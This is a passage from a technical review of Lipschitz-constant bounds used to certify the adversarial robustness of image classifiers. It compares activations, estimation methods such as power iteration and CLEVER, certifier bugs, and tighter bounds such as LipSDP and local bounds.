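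The theorem does not settle the ℓ2 case. Huster and colleagues say that it carries over because a matrix's ℓ2 constant never exceeds its ℓ∞ constant, but for some matrices it does. For example, the layer that copies x into (x, x) has an ℓ2 constant of √2 and an ℓ∞ constant of 1.

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) gives a proof that does apply to ℓ2. It covers networks with one output in which every weight matrix has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The activation can be ReLU or any other function that acts on each unit separately, never decreases and has a slope of at most 1. If the slope of such a network has a magnitude of exactly 1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear. It therefore cannot compute |x|, whose slope has a magnitude of 1 on both sides of zero but which is not linear.

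### How MaxMin keeps the slope that ReLU loses

The proof by Anil and colleagues depends on the length of the gradient as it passes back through the network. No layer in such a network can lengthen the gradient, so a final slope of 1 requires every layer to preserve its length. A ReLU layer sets part of the gradient to zero whenever a unit is off. It preserves the full length only if every unit that affects the output is on, in which case the layer acts linearly. In training, Anil and colleagues found that as they tightened the limit on the Lipschitz constant, more units in ReLU networks stayed on, which somewhat reduced the networks' ability to represent nonlinear functions.

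MaxMin is an activation that takes units in pairs and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller. It only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the length of every gradient, but it is nonlinear because the order depends on the input. To compute |x|, the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, MaxMin puts the positive one first, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. Both layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product bound is also 1. In the example with three points, this network could certify all of them at ε = 0.4.

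Anil and colleagues proved that networks of this type, with limits on their weights and a sorting activation, can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 arbitrarily closely. A weight matrix that preserves length in one direction but shrinks the others still reduces the network's slope, so they used matrices whose singular values all equal 1.

The weakness of ReLU also depends on how the layers are connected. A residual network adds each block's input back to its output, which preserves the slope that ReLU would otherwise remove. Such a block can compute MaxMin with one ReLU, by adding ReLU(x₂ − x₁) to x₁ and subtracting it from x₂. According to *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025), suitably designed residual networks with ReLU can approximate any scalar function with a constant of 1. These designs need their own proof that each block has a constant of 1,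 because the usual rule of adding the constants of the two branches would give the MaxMin block a bound of 3.

Leino and colleagues compared ReLU with MaxMin, which they call MinMax, in their GloRo networks, which include the product bound in the loss. On CIFAR-10, their 6C2F network (six convolutional and two fully connected layers) reached 70.7% clean accuracy and 49.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141 with ReLU and cross-entropy. With MaxMin, it reached 77.0% and 58.4%. The loss modelled on TRADES raised the ReLU network's certified accuracy to 51.0% but lowered its clean accuracy to 67.9%.

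The improvement in both figures fits the theory, because a network that can represent more functions within the same bound doesn't have to give up accuracy to gain certificates. The gain was also greater at a larger radius, as expected, since the limits on ReLU should matter more when less room is left between the classes. On MNIST, certified accuracy with cross-entropy rose by 1.1 points at a radius of 0.3, from 94.6% to 95.7%, and by 12.7 points at a radius of 1.58, from 50.1% to 62.8%.

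On CIFAR-10, however, the ReLU and MaxMin runs also differed in data augmentation, batch size, warm-up and loss settings, so the comparison was not controlled. The ReLU networks were trained at a radius of 0.155 and the MaxMin network at 0.141, and the larger radius alone could lower the ReLU networks' clean accuracy. Some of the gain probably comes from these differences, but the experiment cannot show how much.

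### The case that a global constant is enough

Huster and colleagues objected to the way people compute global Lipschitz constants, but did not conclude that the constants are useless. They showed that if points of different classes are more than c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c is robust at every point to all changes smaller than c/2. For 95% of MNIST images, this would allow a robustness radius of about 2.0.

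Leino and colleagues show in Theorem 3 that if a classifier certifies a finite set of points at radius ε using a local Lipschitz constant at each point, then another classifier exists that gives those points the same labels and certifies them all at ε using a single global constant.

The proof constructs the new classifier by dividing the input space into Voronoi cells, one for each point in the set. Each cell contains the inputs closer to its own point than to any other point in the set. The walls between cells whose points have different labels form the new decision boundary, which is the boundary of a nearest-neighbour classifier. The new score at an input is its distance to the nearest of these walls, divided by ε, and is positive for one class and negative for the other.

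This is the signed distance to the boundary divided by ε, so the score cannot change faster than 1/ε.

Each point in the set also has a large enough score. Two points with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, because the original classifier was robust at ε around both. Any location on a wall between them is equally far from both, so it is more than ε from each, and no other point in the set is closer to it. Every point's score therefore has an absolute value above 1, which is ε times the global constant, so every point has a certificate at ε.

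For the three points at −1, 0 and 1, the construction gives (|x| − 0.5)/ε. A two-ReLU network can compute this score, but the product bound cannot certify it at 0.4. The theorem and the result of Huster and colleagues are therefore compatible. A function with a small enough exact global constant exists, but the estimate for a particular network that computes it may still be too large.

Leino and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also that training may not find such a network. The theorem covers a finite set of points and gives no guarantee for new images. The function in Huster and colleagues' own proof also depends on distances to the training points, and they expected it to generalise poorly. The theorem does show that using a global constant instead of a local one need not, in principle, lead to low certified accuracy, provided that training can choose the function.

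The limit that Leino proved for piecewise-linear networks still applies with MaxMin. Even with the exact Lipschitz constant, these networks certify a radius smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary near its corners, because there they can only approximate that distance, which Theorem 3 uses as its score.

More capacity can reduce this shortfall. Suppose class B occupies the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are negative, and class A occupies the rest. The score max(x, y) has this boundary and a Lipschitz constant of 1. The point (0.9, 0.9) is 1.27 from the boundary, but its score is only 0.9, so it has no certificate at a radius of 1. Adding a third flat piece gives max(x, y, (x + y)/√2), which has the same boundary and constant but raises the point's score to 1.27. It also reduces the distance between the boundary and the furthest uncertified point from nearly 1.41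 to less than 1.09.

One extra piece is a small addition in two dimensions, but Leino argues that real networks could need substantial extra capacity, which might make robustness generalise less well to new data. He suggests activations that can produce curved functions. This limit is separate from overestimation of the constant, but in both cases a loss based on the certificate penalises points that are already robust.

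### Measured bounds before and after training

Leino and colleagues measured how loose the product bound was in their networks. To get a lower bound on the exact global constant, they used gradient ascent to search for the pair of inputs with the steepest change in logit margin, starting from 100 random pairs of test images. They also searched within a radius ε of each of 100 test images and averaged the steepest local slopes they found. They set ε to 1.58 for MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

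| Dataset | Network | Global upper bound | Global lower bound | Mean local lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 54,000 | 140 | 17.1 |
| MNIST | GloRo, ReLU | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| MNIST | GloRo, MaxMin | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 12,000,000 | 1,100 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo, ReLU | 18.9 | 11.4 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo, MaxMin | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Standard | 22,000,000 | 360 | 40.7 |
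| Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo, ReLU | 7.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo, MaxMin | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 11,000 times the lower bound. Certifying an image at a radius of 0.141 with this upper bound would take a logit margin of about 1.7 million, and the network's certified accuracy was zero. Even the exact constant would hardly have helped, because it is at least 1,100 and an image would still need a margin of at least about 155. The network is also not very robust, since it classified only 31.9% of test images correctly under a PGD attack.

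On CIFAR-10, GloRo training with MaxMin reduced the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about 760,000 and the lower bound by a factor of 100. If the lower bounds are close to the exact constants, the network became about 100 times less steep and the estimate became about 7,600 times tighter. Some of the drop in steepness may come from smaller logits, which do not affect the decision boundary, but the tightening cannot, because smaller logits shrink both bounds by the same factor.

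The remaining gap is much smaller. The lower bound is 83% of the upper bound on MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. Leino and colleagues note that their search is harder in higher dimensions, so part of the gap on the larger images may come from the search missing the steepest pair of inputs.

An overestimate can do harm even when the bound is tight after training. On MNIST at 1.58, the ReLU network's lower bound was 94% of its upper bound, compared with 83% for MaxMin, yet its certified accuracy was more than ten points lower. On CIFAR-10 the two activations had similar ratios, 60% for ReLU and 70% for MaxMin. One would expect these results if the theory of Huster and Anil is right. Training would steer a ReLU network away from functions with a loose bound, so the final network would have a fairly tight bound but lower accuracy.

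Trained networks remain far from the function in Theorem 3, whose slope is the same everywhere. Around the average CIFAR-10 test image, the steepest slope the search found in the MaxMin network was 3.7, less than a quarter of the 15.8 in the certificate's denominator.

Leino and colleagues estimated that using the lower bound of 11.0 in place of 15.8 would raise this network's certified accuracy from 58% to about 64%. That is roughly the most that a perfect estimate of the global constant could achieve for this network without retraining, but it is not a valid certified accuracy, because a lower bound cannot support a guarantee. Accuracy under attack was 69.2%, so the remaining gap of about five points must come from something else, such as the difference between global and local slopes, the limits of piecewise-linear scores or adversarial examples that PGD missed.

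## What happens when the constant is underestimated?

An estimate below the exact Lipschitz constant makes certified radii too large, so an input can be certified at radius ε and still lie less than ε from the decision boundary. Such estimates usually come from methods that measure a network's steepness only at some points or in some directions, and so can miss the steepest slope.

### Power iteration approaches the constant from below

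The product bound requires the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which training methods usually estimate by power iteration. For a matrix M, power iteration starts with a vector v, often random, multiplies it by M and then by the transpose Mᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round multiplies v's component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so v gradually turns toward the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is the length of Mv divided by the length of v.

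Suppose M multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 2, so its largest singular value is 3. If v starts at (1, 4), Mv is (3, 8) and the estimate is 8.54/4.12, or 2.07. Without the rescaling, one round turns v into (9, 16), which gives 2.28, and a second turns it into (81, 64), which gives 2.66. The next two rounds give 2.91 and 2.98. Stopping after two rounds leaves the estimate 11% too low.

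The estimate cannot exceed 3, because it is the stretch of one vector and 3 is the largest stretch of any vector. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, give this as a reason not to rely on the method for guarantees, and add that it may fail to converge if the starting vector is at right angles to the direction of greatest stretch. In the example, starting at (0, 1) gives 2 in every round.

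Stopping power iteration early is riskier for large layers. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs, doubles lengths in one direction and leaves the others unchanged. Only about a thousandth of a random starting vector's squared length lies along the doubled direction. The estimate is typically 1.00 at the start, 1.02 after one round, 1.27 after two, 1.85 after three and 1.99 after four. If eight such layers each had an estimate of 1.27, the estimated product would be about 7, while the correct product bound is 256.

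Most implementations reduce this error by saving v and starting from it at the next training step. The weights change little between steps, so each round improves on the last, and Tsuzuku and colleagues needed only one round per step.

An unfinished power iteration gives a number below the product bound, but not necessarily below L, because the product bound usually overestimates L. The two errors may cancel, but this is not guaranteed, so a certificate based on such a number is not a proof.

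Networks built to have a constant of 1 can have the same error if they divide each weight matrix by a power-iteration estimate of its largest singular value, as in one design that Brau and colleagues describe. Dividing the 2×2 matrix above by 2.66 leaves it with a largest singular value of 1.13. Over eight layers with that error, the largest singular values multiply to 2.6, so certificates that assume a constant of 1 could be up to 2.6 times too large.

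### Sampled gradients and CLEVER

Other estimates use gradients. The largest gradient norm of a single score over a finite sample can equal that score's Lipschitz constant but never exceed it.

CLEVER, a method by Weng and colleagues, estimates the local Lipschitz constant by extrapolating from sampled gradients to the true maximum gradient norm. For one image and one rival class, it draws 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the image, computes the gradient of the logit difference at each, and records the largest norm. It does this 500 times. According to extreme value theory, the maxima of large samples can converge to only three families of distribution, and one of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end. CLEVER fits a reverse Weibull to the 500 maxima and uses its upper end as the local Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score is the logit margin divided by this constant,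 capped at 5.

Weng and colleagues found that the distribution fitted the sampled maxima well for nearly every image. But a good fit to the sampled slopes is weak evidence about slopes that no sample reached, and their comparison with attacks shows that the estimate was sometimes too low. If an attack succeeds at distance d, the boundary is no further away than d, so a score above d must come from an underestimate.

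On Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the CLEVER score exceeded the ℓ2 distance of a successful attack for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, usually by a small amount. On two other large networks, this happened for at most 4% of images. The error was greater on a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer. Attacks aimed at the runner-up class succeeded at an average distance of 0.262, while the average CLEVER score for that class was 0.599. A 1996 method by Wood and Zhang, which uses slopes between pairs of sampled points, gave an average of 4.949.

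CLEVER does better in some settings. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares it with a method that gives validated bounds and reports an average error of about −1% for CLEVER. But for a network with 3,000 ReLU neurons, CLEVER's estimate was about 127 at one point in training and below 4 at every other point. The validated method showed that the jump was false. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) compares CLEVER and several other estimators with exact values on small networks, and finds that the estimates get worse as training proceeds. An estimator that works well on an untrained network may therefore be unreliable by the end of training, when its value matters most.

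Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case in which CLEVER fails completely. A vulnerable network is modified to round every pixel of its input to the nearest of 256 levels. The rounding hardly changes the predictions, but it makes the output constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Every gradient CLEVER samples is therefore zero, and the network appears perfectly robust. This is an example of gradient masking, in which gradients give no useful information about how the output changes. Gradient masking also causes gradient-based attacks to fail.

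CLEVER is intended only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps doesn't have. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp. A ramp that takes up a fifth of each step must be five times as steep as the straight line the staircase approximates. Narrowing the ramps raises the true constant and also lowers the chance that a sample lands on one, so there is no limit to how wrong the estimate can be.

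Masking can also happen by accident. Goodfellow gives the example of sigmoid units that saturate until the computer rounds their gradient to zero, and points out that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) responds that CLEVER avoids the saturation problem by using logits, and that many random samples are likely to escape a small region of masked gradients. These are good reasons to expect fewer accidental failures, but they do not answer Goodfellow's main objection, that CLEVER's estimate of a bound may not be a valid bound.

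### How training can make an underestimate worse

An underestimate lowers the margin that the loss requires, so training can meet the requirement while inputs are still closer than ε to the boundary. The error can also grow during training, because gradient descent can lower the estimate K by lowering its ratio to the true constant L. Lowering this ratio tightens an upper bound, but it moves an estimate that is already too low further from L.

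Suppose there is a negative training point at 0 and a positive one at 0.6, and ε is 0.5. These points are too close together for both to be robust at 0.5. The score is −1 up to x = 0.29, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0.31, and stays there. Its exact Lipschitz constant is 100, so with a single score the loss should require a margin of 50.

Suppose K is the steepest of ten slopes measured at random places within 0.5 of a training point. Each measurement has a 2% chance of landing on the steep stretch, so all ten miss it 82% of the time. When all ten miss, K is 0, the required margin is 0, and the training point appears certified at any radius. The loss would be the same if the steep stretch were at 0.05, right beside the negative point. The ten samples also produce no gradient that would flatten the stretch, while cross-entropy still falls as the margin grows, which tends to make the stretch steeper.

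### Too few power iterations in a deep network

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of stopping power iteration too early during training. Their method computes a separate local bound for each image, so each image needs its own power-iteration vectors at every layer. Training can either save these vectors between passes through the data, which takes storage, or start from random ones each time.

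They compared the two options on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141, using the 6C2F architecture with ReLU. To certify the trained networks, they ran power iteration until the vectors had almost stopped changing, which took an average of 137 iterations for one of the layers.

| Starting vectors in training | Rounds | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 76.7% | 69.0% | 0.5% |
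| Random | 5 | 73.7% | 66.8% | 46.0% |
| Random | 10 | 72.0% | 65.8% | 51.6% |
| Saved | 2 | 70.7% | 64.8% | 54.3% |

Two rounds of power iteration from random vectors produced the highest clean accuracy and almost no certificates. Huang and colleagues attribute the low certified accuracy to inaccurate singular values and overfitting. More rounds raised the estimates and therefore the required margins. Certified accuracy then rose, while clean accuracy fell. Two rounds from saved vectors gave more certificates than ten from random ones, which suggests the saved vectors were closer to convergence.

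The network with 0.5% certified accuracy also had the highest accuracy under attack, 69.0%. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between those two figures, but it was clearly much harder to attack than an ordinary network. After standard training, the same architecture classified only 32.5% of images correctly under PGD. Of the images that each network classified correctly without an attack, the network with almost no certificates still classified 90% correctly under PGD, and the one with the most certificates 92%.

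The poor estimates greatly reduced provable robustness without a comparable drop in robustness measured with PGD, probably because training no longer kept the product of the layers' constants close to the network's real steepness. The network could stay fairly flat around the images while its valid bound became too large to certify them. The 69.0% may overstate the network's real robustness, since a stronger attack might lower it. The experiment shows that the training estimate was far below the bound used for certification, but not that it was below the exact constant.

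Anyone who chose among these four networks by clean accuracy and accuracy under attack would pick the one with almost no certificates.

### Training on sampled pairs

The method in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* relies only on its penalty for pairs of points whose outputs are too far apart, without a valid bound on the Lipschitz constant. It makes each pair by adding random Gaussian noise to a training image. This adds one forward pass per batch, which takes far less computation than searching for an adversarial example.

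The constraint, with a target constant of 0.032, applies to an embedding network, which turns an image into a short vector. At the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST still violated the constraint, as did 95% on CIFAR-10 and 55% on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The average ratio of output distance to input distance was 0.028 on MNIST and 0.081 on CIFAR-10. Since the exact constant is at least as large as the average ratio, radii computed from the target would be at least 2.5 times too large on CIFAR-10.

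The real error is probably greater, because random noise seldom points in the steepest direction. The MNIST network turns 784 pixel values into 16 numbers. If it were linear around an image, changes in at least 768 of the 784 independent directions would not affect its output, and most of the noise would lie in those directions. Under that assumption, the steepest slope must be at least √(784/16) = 7 times the average ratio, or about 0.2, which is six times the target. The same calculation for CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs and 64 outputs, gives about 0.56, or 17 times the target. ReLU networks are only piecewise linear, so these figures are rough, but they show how nearly all sampled pairs could meet a target even when the network's steepest slope is far above it.

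A heavier penalty reduced the violations but also lowered clean accuracy, far more on Imagenette than on MNIST. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 cut the violation rate on MNIST from 87% to 4% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. On Imagenette, the violation rate fell from 98% to 13%, but clean accuracy fell from 76% to 31%.

The penalty clearly improved robustness to attack only on MNIST. The strongest model there combined the penalty with a classifier that assigns each image to the class of the nearest learned example. It kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.20, while every model trained without the penalty fell to nearly zero. With the penalty, the average ℓ2 change needed to fool this type of classifier rose from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10, the average change needed was 0.194 with or without the penalty, and on Imagenette the improvement was within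 one standard deviation.

Training on sampled pairs can make a network harder to attack even though its Lipschitz constant is unknown. The paper calls this robustness empirical rather than certified. Its PGD tests used a single random start, so stronger attacks could lower the reported accuracies.

The paper also reports that its preliminary experiments mistakenly used an attack designed to increase the Lipschitz penalty as well as the classification loss. This weakened the attack and made the models look much more robust than they were.

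### When the certifier is wrong

Underestimating the constant during training does not create false guarantees if a sound bound certifies the finished network. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the underestimate resulted in a certified accuracy of only 0.5%. An underestimate in the certifier instead raises the reported certified accuracy.

Tobler and colleagues found an error in the published code for GloRo networks that can make it underestimate the Lipschitz constant. After each round of power iteration, the code divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, a term added to prevent division by zero. If the layer's weights are tiny, the vector can be much shorter than 10⁻⁹ before this division. Dividing then leaves it shorter than 1, which lowers the estimate. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the code's estimate was about 6% too low.

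An underestimated constant can make most of a network's certificates false. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. These changes cancel, so the network's real constant stayed essentially the same, but the code's estimate became very small. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% on the 10,000 test images at a radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so more than 86% of the certificates were false.

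This was a deliberate attack, which someone might use to publish a network with a false claim of robustness. The original code was nearly right on networks that Tobler and colleagues trained normally with GloRo. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, it certified 95.76% of predictions, compared with 95.74% for their formally verified certifier. On CIFAR-10 at 0.141, the figures were 46.42% and 46.12%. They concluded that the original code is good enough for training, but that a verified certifier should issue the guarantees when safety or security depends on them.

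They also found two other ways to obtain false certificates. Extremely small weights could make the computed constant zero, which certifies every output at every radius. A separate bug certified inputs whose logits were all equal, even though these inputs lie on the decision boundary.

Mathematical errors, like coding errors, can cause the constant to be underestimated. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* proposes LipSDP, which computes an upper bound by solving an optimisation problem. Pauli and colleagues showed that the most accurate of its three variants is invalid, using a network with one input and two hidden tanh units. The network closely follows a cosine curve between −π/2 and π/2, so its constant is about 1, but the variant accepts any positive number, however small, as an upper bound.

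The variant fails because it assumes that when the difference between two units' inputs changes, the difference between their outputs changes in the same direction and by no more. In the counterexample, the units receive −x − 1 and −x + 1, which always differ by 2, so the assumption implies that their outputs also differ by a constant amount. The network's output is this difference minus 0.5, so the variant treats the network as constant. But the difference between the outputs varies with x, because tanh is steep near zero and flattens away from it. Pauli and colleagues show that the bound remains valid if the method treats each unit separately.

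### Bounds from above and checks for errors

The simplest remedy is to wait until the power iteration estimate stops changing before certifying anything. Any remaining error still makes the estimate too low, which is unsafe, though the error may be tiny.

Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier uses Gram iteration, which approaches a matrix's largest singular value from above. The method relies on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than the largest singular value. Each round replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value and so makes the largest one larger relative to the others. After n rounds, the method computes the Frobenius norm and takes its square root n times to undo the squaring.

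For the 2×2 matrix with singular values 3 and 2, the Frobenius norm gives an upper bound of √13, or 3.61, on the largest singular value. One round squares the singular values to 9 and 4 and lowers the bound to the square root of √97, or 3.14. A second round lowers it to 3.01. Two rounds of power iteration gave 2.66, so together the two methods place the largest singular value between 2.66 and 3.01.

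The verified certifier is slow because it computes with exact fractions and tracks any error it introduces by shortening them. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes with 11 rounds for a small MNIST network, and 19 hours with 12 rounds for a CIFAR-10 network. The certifier does this only once per network, and then takes about 8 milliseconds to certify an output. A designer can therefore use fast estimates in training and a slow, sound bound at the end. The proof still assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, which no deployed network does.

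Another check is to compare certified accuracy with attack accuracy. Valid certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy, which cannot exceed attack accuracy, so a certified accuracy above the attack accuracy for the same network, images, norm and radius proves that something is wrong. In the MNIST case, the certifier reported 98.42%, but adversarial examples showed that true robust accuracy was at most 13.2%. Checking images one at a time is stricter, because one adversarial example inside a certified radius refutes that certificate even if certified accuracy is below attack accuracy overall.

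A certifier can pass this check and still be unsound, because the attack may be too weak to find its errors. In Goodfellow's staircase example, the zero gradients that mislead CLEVER also leave a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow, so the attack can miss CLEVER's error.

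## Do tighter bounds give better accuracy and robustness?

A tighter upper bound keeps certificates valid and lowers the logit margin required during training at a given radius. If overestimation reduces a network's accuracy, replacing the product bound with a tighter one during training should raise both clean and certified accuracy. Two groups have tested this directly, and both found gains. In research on a related family of bounds, however, training with tighter bounds often gave worse results.

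### LipSDP and its cost

LipSDP uses a fact about ReLU units that the product bound ignores. If a unit's input changes by d, its output changes by some amount e between 0 and d, so e(d − e) is never negative. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP gives each unit i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest number ρ such that

‖output change‖² + 2·Σ tᵢeᵢ(dᵢ − eᵢ) ≤ ρ·‖input change‖²

for every input change and every choice of the eᵢ, including choices that no ReLU could produce. For real ReLU units the sum is never negative, so √ρ is a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Finding the best ρ and tᵢ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which the constraint is that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue.

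The absolute value, computed as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but a product bound of 2. If x changes by δ, the inputs of the two units change by δ and −δ. With ρ and both weights equal to 1, the inequality rearranges to (δ − e₁ + e₂)² ≥ 0, which always holds. LipSDP therefore gives the exact constant, as it does for the pair of layers in which the second undoes the first, where the constant is also 1 but the product bound is 4.

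The difficulty is the size of the matrix, which has a row for every input coordinate and every hidden neuron. One of the smaller CIFAR-10 networks that Huang and colleagues trained has 62,464 neurons, so its matrix would have 65,536 rows and more than four billion entries, though most of them are zero. Training would also require solving the problem again each time the weights changed.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, reduce this computation by replacing the large problem with a sequence of small ones, one per layer. Each step passes the next a matrix that summarises the layers so far, so the computation grows in proportion to depth. A faster variant has a closed-form solution at each step and needs no solver.

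Their method also uses local information. Over a small region of inputs, a ReLU unit may always be off, with a slope of 0, or always on, with a slope of 1. Narrowing the range of possible slopes tightens the bound, and the method updates these ranges as it moves through the layers. As the region shrinks, the bound approaches the network's steepest slope at the region's centre. Xu and Sivaranjani present the method as a way to measure a network whose weights are already fixed.

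LipSDP has been used in training, but only for small networks. The penalty method of Pauli and colleagues uses it to bound the Lipschitz constant. Their algorithm alternates between a non-convex problem that fits the data and a convex one that handles the bound. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) point out in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* that this algorithm is not guaranteed to converge.

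A proposed alternative for networks with one hidden layer starts from a trained network and fixes its output weights, the weights tᵢ in LipSDP's inequality, and which hidden units are on for each training example. Choosing the hidden weights to minimise the prediction error plus a penalty on ρ is then a convex problem, so a solver can find its global optimum. Because the starting network is one of the candidates, the result is never worse than it by that objective. Repeating the process can lower the objective further.

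On some datasets, the resulting networks were both more accurate and more robust to PGD. The tasks were regression, in which the network predicts a number, so there was no decision boundary to examine. The guarantee covers only the training objective, and a lower objective does not ensure better predictions on new data.

### Deleting neurons that stay constant

Huang and colleagues tighten the product bound by restricting it to the ε-neighbourhood of one image, which is all that a certificate at ε requires. They first compute lower and upper limits on each neuron's input over that neighbourhood. If a ReLU's upper limit is at or below zero, its output is zero throughout the neighbourhood, so they delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. The local bound is the product of the reduced matrices' largest singular values. Deleting rows or columns never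 raises a matrix's largest singular value, so the local bound never exceeds the product bound.

To let more neurons stay constant, the method also caps each ReLU at a learned upper threshold θ. A neuron whose lower limit is above its threshold always outputs θ, so the method can delete it too.

The paper's appendix gives a small example network with three inputs, two hidden layers and one output. Both hidden layers multiply their three inputs by 3, 2 and 1, every threshold is 1, and the output adds the three results. The product bound is 3 × 3 × √3, or about 15.6.

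For the input (1, −1, 0) and a radius of 0.1, the first neuron in the first layer receives between 2.7 and 3.3, so its output is always 1. The second receives between −2.2 and −1.8, so its output is always 0. Only the third neuron's output varies, between 0 and 0.1, and the same is true in the second layer. After the deletions, each matrix has a single entry of 1 left, and the local bound is 1, which is exact.

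Part of the fall from 15.6 to 1 comes from removing the looseness of the product bound, which is only about 1.6 times the network's exact global constant of about 9.9. The rest comes from bounding a smaller region. The local bound also depends on the cap, because with ordinary ReLUs the first neuron would vary and the bound would be 12.7.

### Training with the local bound

Huang and colleagues added their local bound to two existing training methods, GloRo and BCP (box constrained propagation). BCP limits the last hidden layer to a ball, whose size depends on the product bound, and to a range for each neuron. From these limits, it computes the worst logits an allowed input change could cause. All the networks in the table use ReLU, and those with the local bound use a capped version. The radius is 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255 (0.141) on the other two datasets.

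| Dataset | Training method | Clean accuracy, product → local bound | Certified accuracy, product → local bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | GloRo | 92.9% → 96.3% | 50.1% → 55.8% |
| MNIST | BCP | 92.4% → 93.0% | 47.9% → 48.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (6C2F) | GloRo | 70.7% → 76.4% | 49.3% → 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (6C2F) | BCP | 65.7% → 70.7% | 51.3% → 54.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BCP | 28.7% → 30.8% | 20.0% → 20.7% |

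Clean accuracy and robustness both improved in every row. With BCP on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD also rose, from 60.8% to 64.8%. Increasing robustness at a fixed radius usually lowers clean accuracy, so an improvement in both suggests that the product bound had been reducing accuracy unnecessarily.

Huang and colleagues also took the network trained using BCP with the product bound and applied the local bound only when certifying it. Certified accuracy rose from 51.3% to just 51.8%. Clean accuracy could not change, because a bound computed after training does not affect the network's predictions or decision boundary.

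The bounds explain why the gain in certificates was so small. For the BCP network, the product bound was 11.35 and the average local bound was 11.08, so switching to the local bound lowered the required margin by only about 2%. For the network trained with the local bound, the two figures were 7.89 and 6.68, a 15% reduction. The product bound alone certified 51.0% of images for this network, almost the same share as for the BCP network, and the local bound added 3.3 percentage points.

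Training had therefore shaped the network so that its local bound was tight. Huang and colleagues found that more of its neurons varied than in the BCP network, even though its local bound was tighter. They infer that training held constant the neurons that contributed most to the bound, leaving the others free to help with classification. Without such training, a local bound helps little. For a conventionally trained network of the same design, the local bound was 480 million, compared with a product bound of 1.5 billion.

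The comparison with BCP is not perfectly controlled, because the activation changed along with the bound and Huang and colleagues report no run that combines capped ReLUs with the product bound. The 54.3% is the best of three runs. Their average was 54.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the average gain over BCP's reported figure was about 2.7 points. Training was also slower, at 70 seconds per pass through the data instead of 26.

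The gain was smaller with MaxMin, which avoids some of the limits that the product bound places on ReLU networks. On CIFAR-10, using the local bound with MaxMin and the BCP loss gave 77.4% clean and 60.7% certified accuracy, compared with 77.0% and 58.4% for GloRo with MaxMin. The losses also differ, but the result is consistent with the idea that a tighter bound helps partly by easing these limits on ReLU networks.

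### LipLT's loop transformation

LipLT, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, instead tightens the global bound with a rearrangement that control engineers call a loop transformation. It writes ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2. The first term is linear, so it can be merged with the weight matrices on either side of the activation, where opposing effects can cancel. The second term has a slope between −½ and ½.

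Consider a layer h(x) = Hx + G·φ(Wx), where W holds the weights into the activation φ, G holds the weights out of it, and H is a connection that bypasses it. If the slope of φ always lies between α and β, LipLT's bound is

K = ‖H + ((α + β)/2)·GW‖ + ((β − α)/2)·‖G‖·‖W‖,

where ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. For ReLU without a bypass, α = 0, β = 1 and H = 0, so the bound becomes ½‖GW‖ + ½‖G‖·‖W‖. Since ‖GW‖ is never more than ‖G‖·‖W‖, this is never above the product bound. It is also never less than half of it.

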